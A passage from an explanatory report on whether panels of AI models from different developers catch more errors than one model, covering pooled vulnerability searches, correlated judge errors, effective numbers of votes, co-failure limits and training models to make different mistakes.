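Snyk (2026), another security company, provides some of the missing comparison. It had five configurations of Claude search ten small programs five times each. Of the 161 findings that did not match a list from Snyk's own scanner, 80 appeared in only one of five identical runs. Of the 158 that did match, 134 appeared in all five. Three runs of one model might therefore overlap more than Echo's three models did, at least on flaws that are easy to recognise. To measure the benefit of using models from different developers, Echo would need to compare its pooled list with one from three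 runs of the same model.

Many of the potential flaws may also be harmless. The models rated 55 of the 121 as severe, and Echo tested these by trying to exploit them. Smith reports that 31 were still rated severe after testing. Echo exploited another 11, but they did less damage than the model had predicted, and it failed to exploit the other 13. GLM-5.3 wrote the test exploits even though it was one of the models under comparison. If it was better at exploiting flaws it had found itself, the results would favour it.

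Japan's AI Safety Institute, which had no product to promote, ran a similar test, described in its *AI Experiment Notes*. Three models found 15, 13 and 13 issues in the same software. Their lists did not fully match, and they rated some of the same issues differently. The model with the longest list had split similar problems into separate entries, so counts of overlap also depend on how the researchers group the findings. Each model made only one attempt in this test too.

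### Pooling findings and agreeing on verdicts

When several models search for flaws, an institution can keep every finding that passes a test, even if only one model reported it. A majority vote on Echo's list would have thrown out 100 of the 121 potential flaws before anyone tested them. Requiring all three models to agree would have left one potential flaw to test.

This works because people can check a reported flaw. An engineer can try the exploit, and if it works, the flaw is real even though two other models missed it. A verdict alone helps an editor much less, because when models disagree, the verdicts don't show which model is wrong.

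Models also have more room to differ when they search for flaws than when they check the same claim. In one project, only Claude Mythos found a flaw that let a 512-byte file crash a program using the software. An Echo researcher told Smith that GLM-5.3 had never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol had examined it for a different kind of attack. Two checkers given the same claim can't miss an error by looking elsewhere. Their mistakes are more likely to come from gaps in knowledge or faulty judgement, which models from different developers often share.

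But like paired verdicts, pooling cannot reveal a flaw that every model misses. Echo's count includes only flaws that at least one model reported, so it does not directly measure how many they all missed. In the calculation above, all three searches miss 166 of the 287 flaws, even though their lists barely overlap. Very different lists may mean only that each model found a small share of the flaws.

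A journal could use pooling by asking models from two developers to list possible errors in a paper, with the evidence for each, instead of asking whether the paper is sound. An editor could then confirm that a percentage is wrong or that a cited study does not support the claim. This would help with mistakes that are easy to confirm once pointed out, but it would not catch a fictitious disease that both models treated as real.

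People also have to check the extra findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 potential flaws in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 90.8% of those reviewed. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119.

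## Does a panel of models do better than its best member?

A panel settles disagreements by vote, so a person does not need to review every disputed item. The panel is worth paying for only if its vote is right more often than its best member alone. Suppose one checker is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 92.8% of the time. If the two weaker checkers make identical errors, they always vote together and outvote the best one whenever it disagrees, so the majority is right only 80% of the time.

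### Nine judges from seven developers

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges, with two models each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The main task was *natural language inference*, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, most readers would say that "A woman is walking her dog" implies "A woman is outdoors", although she could be walking it inside a shopping centre.

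Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets. MNLI and SNLI use the task just described, while in AlphaNLI the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. Kohli also tested the judges on RewardBench, where they pick the better of two replies to a prompt.

| Dataset | Best judge | Panel's majority | Majority if votes were independent | Effective votes |
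|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000. Eleven MNLI items ended in ties, which Kohli broke arbitrarily, so that lead may be luck. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's MNLI accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and removing any one of five other judges also helped.

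Kohli simulated the votes in the column for independent votes. Each simulated judge made the same mix of mistakes as the real one but voted separately from the others. The simulated judges also erred more often on items that the human labellers had disagreed on. The real panel scored lower than the simulated one by 22 points on MNLI, 14 on SNLI and 7.6 on AlphaNLI.

### The effective number of votes

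The last column of the table gives the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. To derive it, let E₁ to E_k be the errors of k judges on an item, each 1 for a wrong vote and 0 for a right one. Suppose each has variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ. The share of wrong votes is the average of the k errors, and its variance is

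(1/k²) × [kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²] = σ² × [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k.

For n independent judges the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Correlations differ between real pairs of judges, so Kohli used the mean, which was 0.391 on MNLI. For nine judges, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As the panel grows, the result approaches 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

| Judges on the panel | Effective votes at φ = 0.391 |
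|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| Unlimited | 2.56 |

The last four judges together add less than a quarter of a vote. If the mean correlation fell to 0.20, the nine judges would be worth about 3.5 effective votes, more than any number of judges could reach at 0.391. *Unanimously Bullish* describes three AI trading signals whose errors had a correlation of 0.96, so together they were worth only 1.03 votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, while a majority of independent signals would have been right 64.9% of the time.

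The effective number of votes measures how much the vote share varies by chance, so it does not determine how accurate the majority will be. The panel had more effective votes on SNLI than on MNLI, yet it trailed its best member by 6.5 points on SNLI and matched it on MNLI.

Choosing judges from different developers made little difference on MNLI. The mean correlation was about 0.44 for the two pairs that shared a developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. Seven judges with the original mean correlation would have been equivalent to 2.09, so the better judges were more correlated with each other than the full panel was. This matches the leaderboard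 studies, in which accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels barely changed these results. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### Unanimous mistakes and ambiguous items

All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were unrelated and every item were equally hard, judges with these error rates would all be right on about 29 items and would almost never all be wrong.

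Members of an independent panel should often disagree. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will dissent about 61% of the time. They suggest treating too little dissent as evidence of dependence, after allowing for easy questions and differences in the advisers' accuracy.

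Kohli's judges gave a unanimous verdict on 319 MNLI items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. If the judges had made their errors independently, about 99.98% would have been right. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the other 681 items. If a person had reviewed those 681 items and labeled them all correctly, accuracy would have been 97.1%, with only the 29 unanimous mistakes left. But that would have meant reviewing more than two thirds of the items.

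Some of the judges' errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the human labellers had chosen the panel's answer. A newsroom faces similar ambiguity when it checks whether a source supports a claim, but not when it checks a date.

Ambiguity cannot explain most of the overlap, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. They were worth even fewer on RewardBench, where each item has a fixed answer.

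Kohli also tested whether difficulty could explain the correlation by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed about equally. The mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Because this measure of difficulty comes from people, misconceptions shared by all the models are not mistaken for difficulty. But human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find hard. When Kohli sorted the items into ten levels of difficulty instead of three, the share of the MNLI shortfall that difficulty explained rose from 6.8% to 13.5%.

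Human panels look more independent than model panels in Kohli's comparison, but the comparison favours them. Ten human labellers were worth an estimated 5.8 independent votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. Kohli did not have each person's full set of answers, so the estimate comes from drawing ten labels at random from the hundred on each item. This treats the labellers as interchangeable and removes any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. The comparison also favours the labellers because they supplied the answers treated as correct.

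### Can a better way of counting votes help?

A majority vote gives every judge the same weight. Kohli tried three alternatives.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Reliability inferred from agreement | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights based on known accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights based on known correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
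| Best judge alone | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

Dawid–Skene, the method that infers reliability, needs no correct answers. It gives more weight to judges whose votes fit the overall pattern of agreement, which can make the panel less accurate if those judges agree because they share mistakes. The other two methods used correct answers to set the weights, then applied those weights to different items. Weighting by correlation produced the largest gain, on RewardBench, but also the largest loss, on AlphaNLI. No method beat the best judge on any of the three datasets where that judge had outperformed a simple majority vote.

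Finding the best judge also requires claims whose correct answers are known. Qwen3-32B was the best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, which an institution could not have known in advance. On MNLI the average judge was right 67.5% of the time and the worst 64.4%, so the panel was a better choice than a judge picked at random. An institution that cannot test its checkers therefore has a reason to use a panel. One that can label a few hundred claims may do better with a single model if that model has a clear lead. The lead must be clear because, with 300 labelled claims, an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

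### Why the first panels did better

These results seem to conflict with those for the panel of three small judges that Verga and colleagues proposed in 2024, which agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 was not on the panel, and the panel also beat each of its members on two of the three sets of single-step questions. Kohli's explanation, that they compared the panel with the average judge, is therefore not quite right. With 1 as perfect agreement with people, the panel scored 0.763 against 0.749 for its best member on one set and 0.906 against 0.902 on another. On the remaining set, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.873 alone and the panel scored 0.867.

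The members' similar quality helps explain why the vote worked. On the first of those sets their scores ranged only from 0.726 to 0.749, so the vote could not overrule a much better judge. The task may also have helped, because all three judges are less likely to share a careless error in matching an answer to the reference than a factual error. Both studies are consistent with small gains when panel members are similarly good and losses when one is far better than the rest.

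### Errors that no vote can correct

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied a limit on any rule that selects one of the models' answers, including a majority vote. Let β be the *co-failure rate*, the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong. On those questions the rule has only wrong answers to select from, so it can be right on at most a share 1 − β of all the questions.

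The most that such a rule can gain over the best model is therefore

(1 − β) − (accuracy of the best model).

The limit does not apply to a person, or to a model that reads the answers and writes a new one. When verdicts only accept or reject a claim, the limit equals the accuracy the panel would reach if every disagreement went to a human reviewer who was always right, because the only errors left would be those that all the models made.

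Most studies report correlations between pairs of models, but an institution cannot work out β from these. The example below, adapted from Chen's proof, has two pools of three models, and each model answers four questions.

| Question | Models that are wrong in pool A | Models that are wrong in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 |

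In both pools, each model is wrong on two of the four questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so every error correlation is zero. Yet β is 0 in pool A and 25% in pool B. The majority votes differ even more. Pool B's vote is right on three questions, while pool A's is right on only one, even though every question gets a correct answer from at least one of its models.

The results on MNLI were similar. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, so a perfect way of choosing among their answers would have been right on 94.9%. The majority vote was right on 72.0%. On most of the items it got wrong, at least one judge had the correct answer but was outvoted.

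### How often every model fails

Chen measured β on several kinds of question. The largest pool had 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open-weight models.

| Task | Models | Questions | Every model wrong | 95% confidence interval for β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 3.0–8.1% |
| Programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 2.6–17.6% |
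| Science, written answers | 18 | 79 | 10 (12.7%) | 6.2–22.0% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | up to 3% |

The best model was right on 83.6% of the mathematics problems, and any vote or selection rule could add at most 11.2 points. The counts of joint failures are small, so the true rates could be quite different. Chen also left out versions of the models that reason at length before answering, and those would probably solve more of the mathematics and programming problems.

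Wrong answer keys may account for some of the joint failures. To guard against this in programming, Chen kept only problems for which a known correct solution passed the tests. For the written science answers, five models from different developers judged whether each answer matched the reference, so the judges' shared errors could affect the result. Chen counted an answer as right if most of the judges accepted it. Requiring all five to accept it would raise β to 24.1%, while requiring only one would lower it to 3.8%.

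Joint failure disappeared when the same science questions were asked as multiple choice, which guessing can explain but the subject cannot. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is less than one in a million. A correct guess lowers β but does little for a majority vote, because it counts no more than a wrong guess. A low β among many checkers that only accept or reject claims could likewise mean that a few of them reject almost at random.

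### Why pairs understate the failures of a large pool

All 67 AI models failed together on more of the mathematics problems than the correlations between pairs would suggest. Chen fitted a standard statistical model in which each question's hidden difficulty affects every AI model, and each AI model also varies randomly on its own. Chen set the strength of the shared effect to match how often pairs failed together. This statistical model predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1% of the problems, and a version that fitted every pair separately predicted 2.3%. The actual rate was 5.2%, about two and a half times the first prediction (90% confidence interval 1.7 to 3.4 times).

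The size of this excess depends on which type of correlation the calculation uses. An earlier version of Chen's analysis treated the ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong scores as if it were the correlation between the hidden quantities behind them. This produced a 32-fold excess, nearly all of which was an artefact.

A small set of questions that defeats every model would explain the remaining excess. In the earlier example of an older pair of models, 5% of claims misled both and each also made unrelated errors on 10% of the others. With m such models, the rate at which all of them fail is

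β = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ᵐ.

β is then 5.95% for two models, 5.1% for three and 5.0% for ten. Adding models soon removes the unrelated errors but cannot bring β below 5%. Chen's fitted model has no such fixed set of questions, so its predicted β keeps falling towards zero as the pool grows. In line with this explanation, the ratio of actual to predicted failures rose from 1.0 for pairs to 2.5 for the full pool.

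A regulator who tested checkers two at a time could therefore underestimate how often a whole panel will accept the same falsehood. The regulator can avoid this by testing the full panel and counting the items on which every member fails.

### When different models beat repeated answers from one

A cheaper alternative to a panel of different models is to ask the best model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and take the majority answer. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in systems where one model combines several answers into a new one instead of taking a majority. On a test of how well models follow instructions, combining six answers from the strongest model gave a win rate of 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for combining answers from six different models.

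Li and colleagues then varied the mix of models on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. Results improved with both the average accuracy of the models and the variety of their answers, but accuracy had the larger effect on all three tests. When the questions came from all three subjects and each model was best at one of them, the best mixture scored 60.0%, slightly more than the 59.7% for repeated answers from the best all-round model. Using the best model for each subject scored 62.7%, but this requires knowing the subject in advance.

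In a further test, Li and colleagues combined 30 answers from one Qwen model. Adding answers from an equally accurate Llama model raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points, while adding answers from a DeepSeek model that was 5 points less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

Chen found a similar pattern with newer models. Across all 455 possible three-model panels from a pool of 15, the majority vote averaged 10 points below the panel's best member on a hard set of multiple-choice questions and 2 points below on an easier set. Chen then restricted the hard test to six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from the best model. By the formula above, three votes from different models in this group are equivalent to 1.63 independent votes, while three from the best model are equivalent to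 1.15.

With three votes on each side, the different models scored an average of 2.7 points higher. Chen divided the data in 60 ways, and the different models scored higher every time, by 1 to 5 points. On mathematics, where their errors had a correlation of 0.59, the advantage was 2.0 points and no longer statistically significant.

Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, found a similar benefit among 11 open-weight models of similar size from different developers. Across seven tests, the best model sampled three times was right 71.9% of the time. Three models chosen at random also averaged 71.9%. The three most accurate models reached 74.7%, and teams chosen for both accuracy and low error correlation reached 75.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing accurate members. GPT-4o, a larger model, scored 79.1%, so an institution that could afford it would have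 done better using it alone.

*Routing* is an alternative to voting in which a program decides which model should answer each question. Chen trained a router on a mixed set of questions, and the models it chose were right 90.6% of the time, versus 90.1% for the best model alone. When Chen gave GPT-5-mini a description of each model's strengths and asked it to choose, it picked the same model for every question. The wording of a question seems to reveal little about which leading model will get it right.

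Panels look better on reasoning problems with many possible answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that the answer different models agreed on was right more often than the answer chosen by any of four models trained to judge solutions. Accuracy also rose steadily with panel size. Panels probably do better here because models that get such a problem wrong tend to give different answers, whereas two checkers that wrongly accept a claim always agree. However, the accuracy for each panel size is an average over every possible panel of that size, so the trend compares larger panels with a typical member, not with the best one.

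Much of the extra cost is avoidable. *LLMs as a Jury* describes asking two models first and bringing in the full panel of four only when those two disagree. When used to check claims, this method saves money but misses every false claim that the first two models both accept.

### Three models or three readings of a question

Another way to get different answers is to change the question. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, had GPT-3.5 write three interpretations of each yes-or-no question. They compared two ways of voting on the answer. In one, a single model answered all three interpretations, and in the other, three models answered the same interpretation. They judged 33% of the questions in a sample from one of their datasets to be ambiguous.

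With OpenAI's GPT models, voting across interpretations scored on average 1.35 points below the best of the three answers, and voting across models scored 3.73 points below. Neither kind of vote usually improved on its best member. The models in each panel came from a single developer, OpenAI or Meta, so the experiment does not show how a panel of models from different developers would compare.

GPT-4 sometimes did better when asked the original question directly than with either kind of vote. On BoolQ, a set of everyday factual questions, it was right 80.4% of the time when asked directly, 77.9% when voting across interpretations of the question, and 77.3% when voting with two other GPT models. But on a set of medical research questions, voting across interpretations raised its accuracy from 68.5% to 81.8%.

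Rosales and Miret report a much larger benefit for Meta's Llama models, where the vote across interpretations beat the best single answer by 11.12 points on average. Part of this gain must come from the scoring. On one dataset, Llama 2 was right on 9.1%, 6.6% and 8.1% of questions under the three interpretations, but the vote was right on 53.8%. A vote can be right only when at least one of the answers is right, so it could have been right on at most 23.8% of questions, the sum of the three. The researchers probably treated unclear answers differently when they counted the votes.

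A newsroom can easily test whether a checker has misread a claim by rewording it. Rewording cannot supply information that the checker lacks, and it is unlikely to correct a falsehood that the checker has learned.

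## Can models be trained to make different mistakes?

Developers train their models to be accurate, and any difference between two models' mistakes is a by-product. A developer could instead use *divergent training*, which means training a model to get different items wrong than another model does. The smallest change a developer can make is to use a new random seed. Changing the training objective is a larger change, and changing the training text is larger still.

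### A different random seed

A *random seed* is a number that sets the random choices in training, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. A developer can train a second model that differs from the first only in its seed.

The cheapest way to get models that make different mistakes is to start from one pretrained model and repeat only the *fine-tuning*, the later training that adapts it to a task, with a different random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example in which a model fine-tuned with two seeds was 60% accurate both times, but the two versions agreed on only 20% of the test items. That is the lowest agreement possible, because two models that are each 60% accurate must both be right on at least 20% of items. Most pairs will agree far more often.

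Systematic mistakes seem to survive fine-tuning with a different random seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested models fine-tuned on the same instructions with three seeds for cognitive biases, which are consistent errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. The bias scores varied between seeds, but their averages across seeds correlated strongly with the original model's scores. In more than two thirds of cases, either most seeds kept the direction of the original bias or the average barely moved.

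Repeating the pretraining as well gives the second model a separate training history. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) released 45 such training runs, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Apart from a few outliers, the runs followed much the same course.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token predictions differed between models of the same size trained with five different seeds. The predictions first became more similar as each model learned how common every word is. They diverged sharply once the models began to use context, then slowly became more similar again. This last change was faster in larger models, while the smallest models' predictions ended about as far apart as they had started.

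The models disagreed most about rare tokens and about nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagreed more at the end of training than before it began. This is encouraging for checking, since a factual claim often depends on a rare word such as the name of a disease. But two small models may disagree about a rare word only because both are guessing.

### Lower loss and shared falsehoods

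Combining models trained with different seeds improves prediction. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models of 300 million parameters on the same 200 million tokens of web text and averaged their predictions. They estimated that the loss would approach 3.34 as they added models, compared with 3.43 if they kept enlarging a single model. Three models together already did better than 3.43. Training each model for longer and with less protection against overfitting lowered the estimated limit for combined models to 3.27, although those settings were not the best for a model used alone.

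An ensemble can predict text much better than its members do and still repeat every falsehood they share, so a lower loss doesn't show that the models make different factual errors. Suppose the next word must be one of two, and one model gives the correct word a probability of 80% while the other gives it 20%. Their average loss, in natural logarithms, is 0.92. If we average their predictions, the correct word gets 50% and the loss falls to 0.69. But if both models have learned a falsehood and give the correct word only 1%, the averaged prediction is also 1% and the loss stays at 4.61.

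Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimated how much of the avoidable loss this kind of averaging removes. They counted as avoidable only the loss above their estimate of the lowest any model could reach. Disagreement between seeds accounted for 5–15% of the avoidable loss, and the rest was common to the ensemble. In the Delphi models, the share due to disagreement rose from 9% at 447 million parameters to 14% at 9.7 billion. A second seed may remove a somewhat larger share of the avoidable loss in bigger models, although this trend depends on the estimate of the lowest possible loss.

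Sharing even part of the pretraining removes much of the disagreement. In the same study, the researchers trained one model up to a certain point and then let two copies continue on the same data in different orders. The share of disagreement lost, compared with fully separate models, was roughly

0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445.

Two copies of a model that split halfway through training disagree about 63% less than two models trained separately, while the developer saves only a quarter of the computing. Pairs of small add-ons trained on one model that was about 63% of the way through its training kept just 9–18% of the disagreement. A newsroom that adapts the same open-weight model twice should therefore not expect two very different checkers.

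### Rewarding disagreement

In 1999 Liu and Yao proposed *negative correlation learning*, which changes the training objective so that a group of models earns a reward for disagreeing. In a common form, the loss for model i is

(fᵢ − t)² − λ(fᵢ − f̄)².

Here fᵢ is the model's estimate, t is the correct answer and f̄ is the group's average estimate. The first term penalises error. The second rewards distance from the average, and λ sets the size of the reward.

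Suppose two checkers estimate the probability that a claim is true. The claim is false, so t is 0. The first checker's estimate is 0.6 and the second's is 0.2, for an average of 0.4. Training moves each estimate against the slope of its loss. If we treat the average as fixed, that slope is 2[(fᵢ − t) − λ(fᵢ − f̄)]. With λ = 0.5, the slopes are 1.0 for the first checker and 0.6 for the second. With λ = 0, they are 1.2 and 0.4. The table shows the estimates after each moves against its slope by a tenth of the slope's value.

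| | First checker | Second checker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| After an ordinary update (λ = 0) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| After an update with λ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

The average improves equally in both cases, but the reward keeps the checkers' answers further apart. In a real model, the update changes weights that also affect how the model judges other claims, so over many updates the checkers may come to rely on different clues.

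The reward comes from an exact relation between error and disagreement. Each model's error is its distance from the average plus the average's own error:

fᵢ − t = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − t).

If we square both sides and average over the models, the cross term disappears, because distances from an average add up to zero. This leaves

(f̄ − t)² = average of (fᵢ − t)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The group's squared error is thus the average squared error of its members minus their disagreement. In the example, the ordinary update gives 0.1280 − 0.0256, or 0.1024. The update with the reward gives 0.1348 − 0.0324, which is also 0.1024. The reward increased disagreement and average error by the same amount, so it did not reduce the group's error on this claim. More disagreement reduces the group's error only when it grows by more than the members' average error does.

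Negative correlation learning and its variants have had some success outside language modelling. Zou (2025), in *Self-Error Adjustment*, reports that a variant with finer control over disagreement beat existing methods on several public datasets. Zou also shows that if the reward for disagreement is too strong, training can lower each model's loss while raising the group's error.

### Differences that do not help

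Rewarding language models for differing from one another has so far had little effect. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained groups of six small models on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. Yunis trained the models in a group one after another and rewarded each for differing from an earlier one. Ordinary groups, whose models differed only in seed, had a loss of 7.68. Groups trained with three versions of negative correlation learning had losses of 7.66, 7.69 and 7.69, none significantly different from that of the ordinary groups.

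Yunis's explanation is that a language model can satisfy the objective with differences that don't matter. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in a large vocabulary, so it can move away from an earlier model by shifting probability among tokens that are unlikely to come next. The objective also rewards differing from the earlier model when that model was right, which can only make the new model worse.

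In a related experiment, Yunis rewarded models for representing the same text differently, and their internal representations did become less alike. But the training signals for predicting the next token stayed almost as similar as before, which suggests the models found new ways to encode the same predictions.

Yunis also tried giving more weight to an earlier model's mistakes. If the earlier model gave the correct token a probability of p, the next model's loss on that token had a weight proportional to 1 + γ(1 − p). With γ = 1, a token the earlier model had given 10% counted about 1.7 times as much (1.9/1.1) as one it had given 90%. This brought the loss to 7.65 or 7.66, again not a significant improvement. Some of the extra weight probably went to words that no model could have predicted.

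Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested a similar reward and measured its effect on loss. They split a small model into two copies late in training and rewarded one copy for disagreeing with the other. The table compares this with an ordinary split and with two separately trained models. Loss and disagreement are in bits per byte of text.

| Pair of models | Average loss | Disagreement | Loss of the combined prediction |
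|---|---|---|---|
| Late split, no reward | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| Late split with reward | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Separate seeds from the start | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

The reward nearly tripled the disagreement between the models, but their average loss rose by almost as much as the disagreement did. Across four model sizes, the higher loss cancelled 93–106% of the added disagreement. Training from the start with a new seed lowered the combined loss more than 30 times as much as the reward did. The researchers applied the reward only in the last part of training, so it might achieve more if applied earlier.

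If many differences between models do not reduce shared errors, developers need a way to recognise those that do. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts. To gauge how differently two models produce text, they estimated how much information it would take to convert one model's answers into the other's. Pairs that differed more on this measure chose the same wrong answers less often on all ten groups of benchmarks, even after adjustment for ability and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, averaging −0.216. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict fewer shared errors after adjustment for this measure.

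This supports Yunis's distinction between kinds of difference, but Tieman and Markou studied existing models. A model trained directly to score high on their measure might also do so in some useless way.

### Where training for difference has worked

The clearest successes are in image recognition. In one test, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to identify the label. Ordinary networks used only the digit, which was easier to recognise. Yunis trained a series of networks and blocked each from using the strongest patterns that earlier ones had learned. The later networks relied on the photograph instead.

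Blocking patterns in this way did not help on a larger image task, but rewarding different internal representations did. Yunis trained ten networks on one collection of images, then used their combined representations to classify images from another. Accuracy was 29.8% when the networks had only different seeds and 35.7% when they were also rewarded for representing images differently. A single, much wider network reached 25.1%. Yunis suggests that networks can differ more without losing accuracy in image recognition than in language modelling, because image recognition has fewer possible answers.

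Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, applied the idea inside a single language model with 500 million parameters. They used up to eight parallel pathways, penalised them for producing correlated representations and combined the results. Scores on six tests of hallucination, the tendency to make things up, rose by 14.6% on average. On three of the tests, which ask the model to recognise invented content, the best scores were still only between 0.45 and 0.52. Guessing would score about 0.5 if the answers were evenly split.

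The method did not improve results on three tests of factual recall (PopQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions). Chakrabarti and Balachundhar had expected this, because separate pathways add no knowledge. Their method may therefore help a checker compare a summary with its source, but not recognise a fictitious disease.

Some methods train models to disagree on unlabelled examples, for which nobody has to supply the correct answers. Yunis cites work from 2022 by Pagliardini and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues that uses examples from the setting where people will use the models. Suppose every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass. One network may learn to recognise cows and another to recognise grass, and both will get the labelled photographs right. Photographs of cows on beaches separate the two. If p and q are the probabilities that the networks give to "cow", a developer can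 add a penalty such as

−log[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

on the unlabelled photographs. The penalty is 1.71 if both networks give 90%, but only 0.20 if one gives 90% and the other gives 10%.

A developer could do the same with recent claims that nobody has checked yet. The second checker would learn to match the correct answers on labelled claims and to disagree with the first checker on the new ones. People would then have to decide which checker was right whenever the two disagreed, so penalising agreement on every new claim would create far too much work. Yunis objects that the developer needs to know the setting in advance. News organisations constantly meet new kinds of claims, and training on last year's sample may not make the checkers differ on this year's claims.

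### Different training text

Changing the training objective also doesn't remove falsehoods from the training text. If several pages describe bixonimania, a made-up disease, as real, a language model lowers its loss by learning to predict that claim. Giving extra weight to text that an earlier model predicted badly could even reinforce the falsehood. A model trained on other pages might never encounter it.

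Suppose the first checker accepts 10 of 100 false claims, six because its training text repeats them and four because of bad guesses. A second model trained on the same text with a new seed might accept all six again and one of the four, so it would catch three of the first checker's errors. If the second model were trained on a different text that contained only three of the six falsehoods, it would accept those three and one of the four, and catch six. It would also learn new falsehoods from its own text, but the first checker could catch many of those.

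One option is an earlier *cutoff date*, the date when a model's training text ends. A model whose text ends in 2023 cannot have learned about bixonimania in training, because the fake posts and preprints appeared in 2024. It could still find them through live web search, or guess from the name that the disease exists. It would also be poor at checking claims about events after 2023.

Models trained only on historical text are an extreme case. One of the University of Zurich's Ranke-4B models was trained on text that ends in 1913. Such a model shares no recent internet rumours with Claude or Gemini, and it might catch a modern misquotation of a Victorian book. But it would repeat the errors of its period and contain no information about antibiotics, so it would be of little use to a medical journal.

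Developers could apply forced diversity to the training text by changing its language or its curator. Text in another language would leave out rumours that circulate only in English, but popular myths cross languages through translation. A newsroom would also have to translate either the claim or the answer, which can introduce new errors. A different curator could help by keeping only trusted sources, although bixonimania also reached a peer-reviewed journal.

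No study seems to have measured whether such changes reduce the number of false claims that two models both accept. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues came closest. They grouped models by how closely related they were and measured how much the models' predictions of new web text disagreed. The table gives the values of their fitted curves at one billion parameters, in natural-log units of loss per byte.

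| Models | What differs within a group | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DataDecide, trained on the Dolma collection | Seed | 0.0207 |
| DataDecide, trained on the C4 collection | Seed | 0.0216 |
| DataDecide, all 13 groups | Seed, or the training recipe | 0.0209 |
| Delphi | Seed | 0.0249 |
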